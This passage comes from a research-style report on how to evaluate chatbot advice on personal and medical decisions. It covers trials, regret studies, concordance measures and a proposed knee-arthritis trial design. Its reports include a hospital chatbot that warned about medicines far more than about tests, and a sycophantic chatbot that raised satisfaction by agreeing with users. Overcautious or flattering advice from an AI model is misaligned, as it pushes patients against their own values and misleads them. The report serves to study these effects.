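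Even so, the offer changed the care patients received. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 87%. The share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. The researchers estimate that among patients who used the chatbot, the prescription share fell by about 27 points and the testing share rose by about 16.

In the conversations Chen and colleagues studied, patients mentioned medicines other than antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies in 11.4% of their messages, but the chatbot brought them up in 58.9% of its replies, usually with a warning. It recommended antibiotics without any caution in 7.8% of the replies that mentioned them, compared with 94.5% for tests. Chen and colleagues think developers make models cautious about medicines partly because they could be blamed for a harmful drug, whereas patients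 and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. When they gave the same opening messages to six widely used models, all six recommended tests far more freely than medicines.

It is unclear whether this was good for patients. Chinese hospitals often overprescribe, so it probably spared some patients drugs they didn't need. An antibiotic for a viral cold is a mistake whatever the patient values, and advice against it should count as accurate. But many prescriptions involve a real trade-off. A farmer at harvest time might accept some side effects to get back to work, while a retired neighbour with the same complaint would rather wait and see. The chatbot tended to push both the same way. Without a record of what each patient wanted, we can't tell which of them it helped.

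The two-week return rate fell by about 1.2 points, but the drop was only marginally significant and might just mean that patients felt less need to come back.

Unexpectedly, patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their visits, found communication with the doctor less smooth, and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Their doctors, however, found them easier to talk to. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer did so in the chatbot group than in the others, so these results are tentative. Hospital records showed no clear change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

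Lower satisfaction could be a bad sign or a good one, since a patient who has read about side effects may enjoy the appointment less because she asks harder questions. The changes in treatment were largest among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and mostly absent among those who stressed their own authority. The same conversation with a chatbot could therefore lead to a choice that fits a patient's goals with one doctor but not with another.

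### Avoiding common mistakes

Another way to judge advice is to see whether it protects people from well-known errors of judgement. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that applies psychology to policy, gave imaginary decisions to 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI. A second could choose to ask Gemini Flash 2.5, a Google model, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to message a chatbot that the researchers had told to ask thought-provoking questions and not to give answers.

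In each scenario, the researchers varied a detail that should not matter and measured how much it changed people's answers. The effects were clearest in the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot.

| Irrelevant detail | Effect without AI | Effect after consulting the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Having already paid in full for a worse meeting room | 29 points more people kept it | 16 points |
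| One unlucky trip on the more reliable route to the airport | 32 points more people switched to the less reliable one | 10 points |
| A random number shown before guessing how many babies are born in the US each day | Median guess moved by about 24,000 | About 2,000 |
| A pointless extra offer in a choice of magazine subscriptions | About 10 points fewer people took the cheap one | About 30 points |

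Each of the first three scenarios has a better answer, and the chatbot helped people reach it. The free room was nicer and more convenient, the route was more reliable regardless of what happened last time, and the number of births is a fact. The airport trip is a case of outcome bias, which also distorts regret, so a chatbot that reduces this bias might help people judge their past decisions more fairly.

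The magazine choice is the only one of the four decisions that turns on personal preference, since whether the print edition is worth the extra money depends on how a person likes to read. In this scenario, the chatbot made people more sensitive to an irrelevant offer. BIT found that the chatbot could recognise the trick, explain it and then recommend the option that the trick was meant to sell. One scenario is not enough to conclude that chatbots do worse when values matter, but it does show that success on problems with a right answer doesn't guarantee good advice on decisions that depend on preferences.

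Asking people questions instead of giving them answers did not significantly reduce the effect of money already spent. It did make people more consistent about two moral dilemmas, one about saving five people by diverting a train onto one person and the other about saving them by pushing someone in front of it. The usual gap between the two answers shrank by about 14 points. But consistent answers don't necessarily match a person's values, because someone who thinks it is worse to use a person as a means than to divert a danger has a good reason to answer the two dilemmas differently.

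Many participants dropped out, which makes all of these results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those with the questioning one. BIT calculated that some effects could shrink substantially or reverse if the dropouts had differed from the rest in the worst possible way. The help also didn't last. When everyone faced two similar decisions without AI, the groups did not differ in how strongly the irrelevant details affected them.

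### What each measure can show

A researcher who used these outcomes to compare two chatbots could easily pick a different winner with each.

| Measure | What it can show | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Whether advice affects what people do | The user follows advice that doesn't suit her |
| Satisfaction | Whether people like the adviser and might return | The adviser agrees with everything she says |
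| Well-being | Whether people do better or worse afterwards | She moves for good reasons and has a lonely first month |
| Concordance | Whether choices fit what people said they wanted | She was wrong about the rents, or the advice changed her ratings |

Reliance is the measure most easily confused with success. In a hypothetical group of 100 users with job offers, moving fits the stated values of 50 and staying fits those of the other 50. Anyone who rejects the advice does the opposite of what it recommends.

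| What happens | Users who follow the advice | Choices that fit users' values |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot tells everyone to move, and 80% of each group follow it | 80% | 50% |
| The chatbot recommends what fits each user, and 80% follow it | 80% | 80% |
| The chatbot tells everyone to move, but only 20% of those better off staying follow it | 50% | 80% |

The first two chatbots have the same rate of reliance, though the first gives half its users the wrong advice. In the third case, the advice is just as poor, but most users who get the wrong advice ignore it. A drop in reliance could therefore be an improvement. The third case also shows that a chatbot can score well on concordance because its users ignore its wrong advice.

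Satisfaction is worth measuring because people will not use an adviser they can't stand. But it mostly reflects how the conversation went and is a poor measure of the decision. The sycophantic chatbot raised satisfaction by agreeing with people, and a chatbot that gave patients reasons to question their doctors may have lowered it.

Measuring well-being can reveal harm that other measures, such as a concordance score, would miss, because a person can choose exactly what she said she wanted and become depressed. Luettgau and colleagues checked whether anyone's symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. Symptoms worsened for roughly 6–8% of people in every condition, including the hobby group, so there was no sign that the advice caused this.

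Concordance is the only one of the four measures that compares the choice with the person's own goals. Researchers have begun to use it in studies of AI, including the trial of the AI-enabled decision aid for knee arthritis. One of the studies of regret about AI also used a medical instrument, the Decision Regret Scale (DRS), but only for an imagined decision. The knee patients faced a real decision with a short list of known options and goals, which someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, partner or city doesn't have.

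## Stakes, reversibility and whether the user can check the outcome

People ask chatbots about both buying laptops and having operations, and the same score can mean different things for each. Much of the difference comes from the decision's stakes, reversibility and checkability. Stakes are how much the wrong option would matter to the user, by her own standards, if she had to live with it. Reversibility is how fully and easily she can undo the choice. Checkability is whether, and how soon, she can find out if she chose well. The evidence on these properties comes from psychology experiments, medical research and surveys of regret, and none of these studies tested AI advice.

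Four decisions differ on all three.

| Decision | Stakes | Can she undo it? | When can she judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a laptop | Usually low | Yes, until the shop's return period ends | Within days |
| Changing an antidepressant | Often high | Mostly, though stopping some medicines causes withdrawal symptoms | She soon knows how she feels, but may never know why |
| Accepting a job abroad | High | Partly, since she can come home but may not get her old job back | After months or years |
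| Having a knee replaced | High | No | She can judge the pain within a year, but never whether exercise would have been enough |

Stakes, reversibility and whether the user can check the outcome can vary independently. A shop's no-returns policy makes buying a laptop irreversible, but doesn't change how much it matters which laptop the buyer ends up with. Eating a sandwich and having a knee replaced are both irreversible, but the knee replacement has much higher stakes. A person can stop taking a painkiller or a statin at any time, but she can judge the painkiller within hours and may never know whether the statin prevented a heart attack.

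Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Leiden University's project description *Choice-related stress and uncertainty* lists quitting a job among irreversible decisions, yet some people go back to a former employer. The options in a single decision can also differ in reversibility. A patient can't undo a knee replacement, but if she chooses exercise instead, she can still have the operation next year.

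### How much is at stake

#### Is a long questionnaire worth the time?

The survey of Canadians with chronic pain by Naye and colleagues had 50 questions and took about 30 minutes. A questionnaire of that length with a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a mistake would be worth a user's time only if the mistake would take her more than 50 hours to deal with. She would be right to skip it when buying a laptop, which takes an afternoon to return, but it would be worth answering before a move abroad if she could lose a year to a bad one.

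This calculation assumes that the questions help the person who answers them. If they only help a researcher compare chatbots, the researcher can pay respondents for their time. Brodney, Valentine and Sepucha (2021), in *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions*, tested a version of the DQI for people with symptoms of depression. They paid patients $20 or $30 for the main survey, and 80% of those who received it returned it.

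Shortening a questionnaire can also make it less reliable. When patients retook the depression knowledge test after four weeks, test-retest reliability (ICC) was 0.65 for the full ten questions and 0.57 for a five-question version. One question about what the user wanted seems enough for a laptop purchase, but ten more minutes of questions seem justified for a knee replacement, where recovery takes months.

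#### Trivial and imagined choices

Researchers often study small choices because they can offer them to anyone. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, asked 60 students to rank nine art posters, then let each choose a free copy of the poster they had ranked third or fourth. Twenty-two of them (37%) took the one they had just ranked lower.

A score that compared rankings with choices would count all 22 as mismatches. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that some may have had no strong preference between the two, and that others may have chosen for reasons outside the ranking, such as already owning a poster by the same artist. Neither explanation means that anyone chose badly. In another experiment, students gave up one of two photographs they had taken and printed themselves, and only 10 of 55 (18%) gave up the one they had said they liked more. The designs differ too much to attribute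 the difference in results to stakes alone, but people's choices may plausibly follow their stated preferences more closely when they care more about the result.

Imagined choices raise a different problem, because people may not know how they would feel. In both experiments, some students predicted how much they would like what they had chosen, with and without the option to exchange it. They expected the option to make no difference, but it did. These students had the actual photograph or poster in front of them, so someone who only reads about an operation or a job abroad has even less to go on. This is a reason for caution about the many values clarification trials that used hypothetical decisions, and about the experiment in which people imagined regretting their use of ChatGPT.

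Researchers sometimes avoid combining decisions with different stakes. Naye and colleagues excluded people with cancer pain because their decisions often involve survival as well as pain relief, which could change how they experience regret. Higher stakes also seem to make regret stronger. Time's *Survey*, an article on research into people's biggest regrets, reports that regrets about serious losses such as divorce were stronger than those about mild ones such as an argument with a spouse. A chatbot that people consult about their marriages could therefore have a worse average regret score than one they consult about laptops, even if it gives better advice.

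#### Serious mistakes disappear in an average

Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot, 980 about purchases and 20 about surgery. 95% of the shoppers end up with an option that fits their stated values, but only half of the patients do.

| | People | Choices that fit | If the chatbot did equally well on operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to buy | 980 | 931 | 931 |
| Operations | 20 | 10 | 19 |
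| Overall score | | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Ten of the 20 patients received the wrong treatment. If the chatbot had done as well on operations as on its other advice, only one would have. Yet the overall score is less than one percentage point lower, and a developer could easily recover that by slightly improving the chatbot's advice about headphones.

One remedy is to weight each decision by its stakes, but someone then has to decide how many bad laptop purchases equal one unwanted operation. It is simpler to report high-stakes decisions separately and have a person read every serious mismatch. Even then, if a serious mismatch affects only one in 1,000 users, a study of 500 users will miss it more often than not.

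### Whether the user can change her mind

#### Are people happier with choices they can't undo?

Most people like to be able to change their decisions. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange its posters. The experiment's results suggest that this group was less satisfied than the other.

In the photography experiment, students printed their two favourite pictures and had to give one up. The researchers told some that the choice was final and others that they could swap the prints within the next few days. Over those days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept to the one they had given up more strongly than students who could still swap. The difference remained about a week after the swap period ended, though by then it was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

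Students who knew that their choice was final may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert waited until the students in the poster experiment had chosen before telling them whether they could exchange their posters. Fifteen minutes later, students who had to keep their poster had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 of a place on average, while those who could exchange it had hardly moved it.

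Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people look for the good in whatever they can't change. Someone who buys a tiny sports car starts to enjoy how snug it is if the sale is final, but keeps noticing how little room there is if they can still return it.

These comparisons involved only 25 and 29 students, and the main results were close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.03 and p = 0.05), so the true effect could be much smaller. *Keeping one's options open* (2011), a later pair of experiments at the University of Amsterdam, provides some support from a different kind of test. People who had made a reversible decision regretted it more and did worse on a test of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers think that people keep going over the options while they can still switch.

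*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, goes too far in saying that research has "unequivocally" shown reversible decisions to produce less satisfaction and more regret. Gilbert and Ebert themselves accept that the chance to change one's mind may increase satisfaction when people know little about an option beforehand. Their examples are a job and a place to live, both of which a user who moves abroad has to choose.

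#### Regret where there is still a chance, or where there is none

Studies of regret about life decisions have mixed findings. *What We Regret Most . . . and Why* (Roese and Summerville, 2005) combined 11 data sets covering about 3,000 people, most of them women. Education accounted for 32% of the regrets, careers for 22% and romance for 15%. Roese and Summerville argue that people regret most where they could still do something about it. For example, adults can nearly always go back to college, so they never have to accept having left.

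Education could come first for other reasons. It affects income, work and often whom people marry, so a person who is unhappy with any of these can trace the problem back to school. The ranking is also based on how often people mention a regret, not how strongly they feel it.

By contrast, Beike, Markman and Karadogan (2009) proposed that regret is strongest when people have lost the chance to put things right. Research described in Time supports this view. The researchers expected more regrets about problems people could still fix, but found that "individuals regret lost opportunities the most", especially when they had no sense of closure.

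Summerville's *The rush of regret* offers a way to reconcile these findings by separating whether a person can undo a particular outcome from whether she can still get what she wanted another way. If the user turns down the job abroad and the employer hires someone else, she can't undo that, but she can apply for other jobs abroad.

Summerville studied how each kind of opportunity affects regret by surveying 233 women who had just learned whether a sorority, a social club for women students, had accepted them. She surveyed them again up to four times over the next three months. Women who thought they could still fix a particular incident regretted it less at first. Women who thought they could still achieve what they had wanted from joining also regretted the outcome less at first, but their regret faded more slowly.

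So a remaining opportunity may reduce regret at first and then prolong it. This would explain why researchers who ask about recent events reach different conclusions from those who ask about whole lives. But this is one study of one kind of event at one university, and nobody assigned the women to have more or less opportunity. Regret also fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the three months, so the study may have been too short to show whether those who still had a chance eventually regretted more.

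Reversibility may matter less than whether the person acted against her own principles. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers et al., 2016) asked 500 New Zealanders to describe the greatest regret of their lives and rate its intensity from 1 to 9. Of the factors compared, the strongest predictor of intensity was whether the decision had broken one of the person's own rules for living, such as putting family first. The next strongest was whether the decision concerned a social area of life, such as family or friendship. This is some evidence that regret reflects a poor fit with values as well as bad luck. But the decisions were about 22 years old on average, and someone who has suffered from a choice for that long may have adopted the rule because of it.

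#### Why low regret can mislead after an operation

If people make the best of what they can't change, low regret after an irreversible choice is weak evidence that they chose well. The poster itself was no better after 15 minutes. A patient with a new knee has much more time to adapt and a far stronger reason to do so, so some of her contentment a year later may come from adaptation. That contentment is real and should count in a measure of well-being, but it is little evidence of how good the adviser was if she would have become just as content with a different treatment she couldn't undo.

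Comparisons between treatments could be unfair for the same reason. Patients who choose exercise can still have the operation, so they may keep wondering about it, while patients who had surgery have nothing left to decide. If the poster result carried over to knee treatment, surgical patients would report less regret even if both groups had chosen equally well and had the same pain. Nobody has shown that it does, but a researcher who found less regret among surgical patients should consider this explanation before crediting whoever recommended surgery.

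Concordance scores have the same problem when patients rate their goals after the operation, so recording the user's values before the decision matters most when they can't undo it.

Reversibility can also change what people choose. In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, participants imagined buying a flat and selected its optional features. Those who could later change their selections picked more features and spent more. A researcher comparing advice on reversible and irreversible purchases would therefore be comparing different choices as well as different feelings about them.

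#### What a reversal can show

When a choice is reversible, a researcher can look at what the user does instead of asking how she feels. Returning a laptop takes some effort, so it is stronger evidence of how she feels than a tick on a form.

People reverse decisions for many reasons, so a reversal counts against the original advice only if the user's goals and circumstances had not changed and the option failed to meet those goals. Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007) argue that consumers reverse decisions mainly to get something better, and less to rid themselves of regret. A user may return a laptop that suited her because another shop now sells it for less. Someone may leave a job abroad after two years because she has achieved all she went for, or because her father has fallen ill.

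Keeping something is just as ambiguous. Only one of the students who could swap their photographs asked to, though they were less attached to their prints than those who could not. Gilbert and Ebert also point out that shops can offer refunds but make returns difficult, for example by insisting on the original tags. A low return rate may then reflect the rules.

Good advice can lead to more reversals. Suppose a chatbot tells the user to buy two laptops, try both for a week and send one back. She will probably end up with the one that suits her better, but she will have returned half of what she bought. To interpret a reversal, a researcher has to ask the user why she reversed the decision and whether she had planned to from the start.

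### Decisions that people keep revisiting

Most of the instruments are designed for one-time decisions, but patients with depression start, stop and change treatments as their symptoms change. The DQI tested by Brodney and colleagues shows how these changes affect a concordance score.

The first difficulty was defining the decision. Focus groups showed that patients often considered both medicine and counselling, but sometimes decided about them at different times instead of weighing them against each other. The developers therefore wrote separate questions for the two treatments.

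For medicine, a simple match score compared whether patients said they had wanted to take an antidepressant with whether they said they had used one in the last 12 months. 370 patients could be scored.

| | Took medicine | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to | 162 | 22 |
| Did not want to | 51 | 62 |
| Unsure | 45 | 28 |

The 162 and the 62 count as matches, which gives a score of 60.5%. Half of the 146 mismatches were patients who were unsure, and leaving them out raises the score to 75%. For knee surgery, being unsure should arguably count as a mismatch, because the patient can't undo the operation. A patient who is unsure about an antidepressant may reasonably try it and see how it goes.

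The 51 patients who took medicine they did not want look more worrying. By the paper's own counts, they were 45% of those who did not want it, although the paper reports 52% and calls them a majority. Some may have given in to a doctor, and others may have changed their minds, as in the following imaginary case.

Carol wants to try an antidepressant in March. It makes her feel sick, so she stops in May. In September, with the nausea in mind, she answers no to a survey question about whether she wanted to take medicine. She answers yes to another about whether she has taken any in the past year. She counts as a mismatch, although she did what she wanted in both March and May.

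The measure can also wrongly count a patient as a match. If she wanted medicine in January but her doctor refused it until November, she would answer yes to both questions despite going ten months without the treatment she asked for.

The usual reliability check is also harder to interpret here. When patients answered the preference question again after four weeks, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.66. Brodney and colleagues had assumed that answers would not change in that time because the question was about the past. But a patient who is still deciding each month whether to continue may have a new view of what she wanted, and that would lower the ICC just as careless answering would.

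A model-based score did not solve the problem. Of the seven goals, only avoiding antidepressants helped predict who took them when the researchers considered several goals together. The average predicted probability of taking medicine was 0.79 for patients who wanted it, 0.71 for those who were unsure and 0.56 for those who did not want it. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model would predict medicine for the average patient in every group, partly because 81% of the patients used to fit it had taken medicine. Brodney and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inattention to patients' wishes, a general bias towards medicine or poor questions.

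Patients whose treatment matched their preference were more willing to make the same decision again. But bad outcomes could produce this result even if no one chose badly. Carol's nausea, for example, would have made her unwilling to repeat the decision and also caused her to be counted as a mismatch.

A better method would treat each change of treatment as a separate decision. Carol would state her preference in March and again in May, and researchers would compare each answer only with what she did next. Chatbots could make this easier, because a user who comes back every few weeks can answer one question each time. Researchers would have to avoid counting a returning user as a new person at every visit.

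### Whether the user can tell how it turned out

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, the economists Darby and Karni (1973) distinguished qualities that buyers can judge before they buy, qualities they can judge after using a product, and "credence" qualities, which are expensive to judge even then. A credence good is one whose value depends heavily on credence qualities. Their example was appendix removal. The patient feels much the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so she has to trust the surgeon who said it was.

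Most decisions have some outcomes the user can check soon and others she can check only much later or never. The laptop's owner knows its weight in the shop and its battery life within a week, but she may never know how well it protects her data. The knee patient can judge her pain within a year and may wait 20 years to learn how long the joint lasts. The user who moves abroad will eventually know whether she likes her life there, but never how she would have felt if she had stayed.

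A patient who changes antidepressants can tell whether she feels better, but not whether the new medicine was responsible. According to the depression knowledge test, about a third of people with moderate to severe depression who do nothing about it feel better within a year. If 50 of every 100 people who start a medicine feel better within that time, and 33 of them would have improved anyway, most of those who credit the medicine are mistaken. The same problem applies to changing from one medicine to another, though the numbers would differ.

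When users can't check the outcome of a decision, their regret and satisfaction mostly reflect what they believe happened, and that belief may come from the adviser. This limits any score that depends on how things turned out. For example, if a chatbot recommends a useless change of medicine and the patient happens to recover, she will be satisfied, report little regret and probably trust the chatbot more.

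#### Learning about the option not chosen

To know whether she chose well, a person also needs to know how the other option would have gone. Warren (2022), in *Researchers have identified a “hidden source of regret”*, describes a series of studies suggesting that not knowing doesn't spare people regret, because they tend to overrate options they rejected and never learned about.

This can happen without any wishful thinking. Suppose the user has three job offers abroad, and each would give her a life worth 50 points out of 100, but she guesses 65, 60 and 40. She takes the job she rated at 65 and finds that it is worth 50. She never tries the job she rated at 60, so she still believes it was worth that much. She now regrets her choice, even though neither of the other jobs would have been better.

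The runner-up is especially likely to cause this, since the person may have nearly chosen it only through overestimating it. She can correct her estimate from experience only for the option she takes.

Seeing the rejected option should therefore often reduce regret, and Sanchez (2022), in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, reports that it may. But a user who turned down a job will probably feel worse if she learns that the person who took it now runs the company.

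Learning how a rejected option turned out changes a user's regret without changing the choice, which makes it harder to test advice by measuring regret. A laptop buyer can read reviews of the model she rejected, and someone who left a job can hear how her old colleagues are doing, but a patient who had knee surgery can't see how her life would have gone without it. Not knowing may increase her regret, while being unable to undo the surgery may reduce it, and it is unclear which effect is larger. If a researcher shows one group of users how their rejected options turned out, the comparison group needs the same information about theirs.

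#### Scores that don't wait for the outcome

Concordance scores avoid much of this difficulty because a researcher can calculate them on the day of the decision from the user's goals and her choice, without knowing whether the appendix was diseased or the other job was better.

Measures of whether a decision matches a user's values depend on the user having correct beliefs about the options, and those beliefs are often wrong. In the depression survey, 83% of patients did not know that counselling and medicine work equally well for mild depression, and most thought that counselling was better. If a patient turns down medicine for this reason and gets counselling, her decision counts as a perfect match even though it rests partly on a mistaken belief.

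Whether a user discovers that a chatbot has misinformed her depends on how easily she can check the outcome. A laptop buyer who is told that a heavy model is light will find out when she picks it up, but a patient who is wrongly told that therapy works better than pills is unlikely to learn otherwise from experience. A knowledge test is therefore most valuable for the decisions that users can least check, which are also the ones where a high concordance score or a low regret score would look most convincing without it.

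The best way to score each of the four decisions depends on which of these problems is worst. The researcher can score the laptop purchase just by watching what the buyer does, but has to start measuring the other three before the user decides.

| Decision | Most informative score | When to take it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a laptop | Whether she keeps it, with one question about why | When the return period ends | She keeps a poor choice to avoid the trouble of returning it |
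| Changing an antidepressant | Simple match and a knowledge test | At every start, stop or switch | She answers about an earlier decision, or was right to try a medicine while unsure |
| Accepting a job abroad | Dissonance score based on baseline values, then regret about the option | Ratings before any advice, choice when she accepts or declines, regret after about a year | The list of goals omits what mattered most to her, or life abroad changes how she judges the choice |
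| Having a knee replaced | Simple match and a knowledge test, with a dissonance score based on baseline values | Ratings before any advice, the rest just before the operation | An adviser persuaded her to want surgery, and only the baseline ratings show it |

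## Designing a test of an AI adviser

The choice of whether to have a knee replaced is a good one to use in a first trial of an AI adviser. Researchers already have a tested list of goals and facts for this choice, and surgeons turn away patients who are unsuited to the operation.

Researchers can recruit enough people to talk to a chatbot about their health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 experiment, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three language models or a control group. Participants decided what to do in imagined medical situations, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and the researchers compared their decisions with doctors' answers. A knee trial would need patients with a real decision to make, who are harder to find. It also couldn't score their decisions against doctors' answers, because either treatment can be right.

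### The steps

1. Recruit people with knee arthritis who are waiting to see a surgeon and have not decided on a treatment.
2. Use a list of goals and facts that patients and clinicians drew up without the tested chatbot.
3. Before giving any advice, ask each person to rate the goals, name a preferred treatment and answer the knowledge questions.
4. Randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot, read a neutral information sheet or talk to a trained human adviser.
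5. A few days later, before the surgeon's appointment, ask for the ratings and knowledge answers again.
6. Record the treatment each person chooses, ask for the ratings once more, and check six months later what treatment the person has had.
7. Ask about regret a year after the decision.

The full DQI is worded for people who have already decided, but the MGH Health Decision Sciences Center offers a shorter worksheet for use during the decision, and researchers can ask its goal and knowledge questions at any point. The terms of use allow researchers to adapt the form to a particular condition but not to change it in other ways. A question about what else matters, where the man with the repair shop could write "keeping my customers", should therefore go on a separate page.

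The chatbot being tested should not help write the list, because a consideration missing from its advice would probably be missing from its list too. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) compared how 100 Americans and six language models available in 2024 completed 30 tasks. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. For example, three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. Newer models may behave differently, but a researcher can avoid the problem by asking people what belongs on the list.

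Asking people to rate their goals before they get advice could change what they choose, because the rating resembles a values clarification exercise. All three groups do it, so the comparison stays fair, but the results may not apply to ordinary users, who don't rate their goals before opening a chatbot. To test this, the researcher could have a random tenth of each group skip the first ratings and check whether their choices differ from those of the rest of the group.

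A change in the patient's ratings before the appointment probably comes from the advice, while a change afterwards may come from the surgeon or from the patient justifying her choice to herself.

Researchers should record both the choice and the treatment received, because plans change. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which ten Danish surgeons used a booklet with their patients and ten did not. In the booklet group, about 65% of patients were initially scheduled for surgery, but six months later 79% had undergone it.

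In the knee trial, the surgeon's appointment also protects patients from bad advice, because nobody would have an operation based on the chatbot's advice alone. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a feasibility study, concluded that its system might help patients reflect on their preferences but was not ready to recommend treatments on its own.

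### What each comparison isolates

The chatbot and the human adviser should both work from the facts on the information sheet and have the same amount of time with each person. Otherwise, a difference between groups might only mean that one adviser had better facts or more time to explain them.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result that would count against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and sheet: fit with baseline values | What the conversation adds to the facts | A worse fit, or no useful gain in a trial large enough to detect one |
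| Chatbot and human adviser: fit with baseline values | Whether a chatbot helps as much as a person with the same facts and time | A worse fit |
| Chatbot and sheet: change in ratings before the appointment | How far the conversation moves stated values | Choices that fit the later ratings better but the baseline ratings worse |
| Chatbot and sheet: knowledge | Whether the conversation teaches people or misleads them | Lower scores |
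| Chatbot and sheet: regret about the option | Whether people come to think they chose wrongly | More regret among people with the same treatment and similar results |

A change in ratings is not a fault in itself. Regret is harder to compare between the chatbot and the human adviser, because people may feel more regret about relying on a machine than about relying on a person.

The researcher should decide before the trial which comparison matters most and how large a gain would be useful. The researcher should also analyze everyone in their assigned group, even people who never opened the chatbot. Dropping those people would mean comparing only people keen enough to use the chatbot with everyone assigned the sheet.

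With enough money, the researcher could add to the knee trial a group whose chatbot comments on people's reasoning but never recommends anything. Comparing this group with one whose chatbot does make recommendations would show how much the recommendation itself affects the choice. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison between two assistants for choosing investments. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down their reasoning and then commented on it. The 21 participants were evenly split over which they preferred. They invested on behalf of an imaginary cautious 40-year-old, so the study did not test whether either assistant helped them follow their own values.

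### How many people the trial needs

To compare the share of choices that fit people's values in two groups, a researcher can use a standard formula for the number of people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share expected without the chatbot and *p*₂ is the share expected with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

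If the share rises from 25% to 40%, the part in square brackets is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.4275, and the squared difference is 0.15² = 0.0225. So *n* = 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 150.

| Share without the chatbot | Share with the chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | About 150 |
| 44% | 54% | About 390 |
| 70% | 75% | About 1,250 |

Detecting a rise of 5 points takes roughly nine times as many people as detecting a rise of 15, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gain. The MGH guide gives 150 as the sample size for a rise from 25% to 40% but doesn't mention that this is the number per group, so a trial with three groups would need 450.

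The Danish trial suggests which row is realistic. About 44% of patients who had the usual consultation were well informed and received the treatment they preferred, so a trial that used this combined measure could look for a rise to 54%. But 74% received the treatment they preferred, including some who weren't well informed. A trial that measured only whether patients received their preferred treatment would have much less room for improvement and would probably need over 1,000 people per group.

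Some people will also drop out. In *A co-designed patient decision aid supports the decision quality*, an Australian trial of a printed aid for knee patients, 173 of the 216 participants (80%) answered the main questions two weeks after their appointment. At that rate, a researcher who needed 1,250 complete answers per group would have to recruit about 1,560 people per group, or nearly 4,700 for three groups.

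A trial can find large effects on other measures and still be too small to show whether an aid improves concordance. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, studied 129 knee patients. Their aid used machine learning to predict each patient's results from surgery. It raised patients' scores for how well the decision was discussed by 20 points out of 100. Treatment was concordant for 84% of the patients who used the aid (58 of 69) and 73% of those who did not (44 of 60), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The trial would have needed more than 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

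The same caution applies to a pilot trial of a chatbot about genetic testing for hereditary cancer. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports average decisional conflict of 33 with the chatbot and 53 with usual care. Average regret was 17.5 with the chatbot and 37 with usual care. The researchers call the trial exploratory and underpowered, meaning it was too small to give reliable answers.

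A trial also needs enough participants for a null result to be informative. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 581 patients and found that good decisions were about equally common with and without the booklet (43% and 44%). But the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.7 to 1.2, so the booklet could have raised the share of good decisions to about 53% or lowered it to about 31%. In the Australian trial, the printed aid multiplied the odds of a good decision by 3.7. If 40% of people decide well without an aid, about 71% would with one. The two groups in that trial were equally satisfied with how they had decided, so measuring only satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

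A researcher would need fewer people to compare average dissonance scores than to compare shares. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 100 people per group are enough to detect a difference of one point. But the smaller test is only useful if the dissonance score measures something worth knowing.

The group advised by humans needs many advisers as well as many patients. If three nurses advised everyone, one unusually good or bad nurse could decide the result. The chatbot group has only one adviser, so its result applies only to that version of the chatbot with those instructions. The developer could replace that version before the patients have finished answering questions about regret.

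### Advice about anything

A DQI covers one decision, but people ask chatbots about nearly everything. A chatbot that advises well on knee treatment may advise badly on job offers, where the facts differ for every user. To find out what users want from such decisions, researchers could give them a fixed list of goals, ask them to write their own, or have a language model infer their values from conversation.

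#### Fixed lists

A researcher could choose ten common decisions, such as whether to accept a job in another city, and develop a list of goals for each. Everyone facing the same decision would then rate the same goals, which makes results easy to compare. But each list takes months of work, and the test would cover only those ten decisions.

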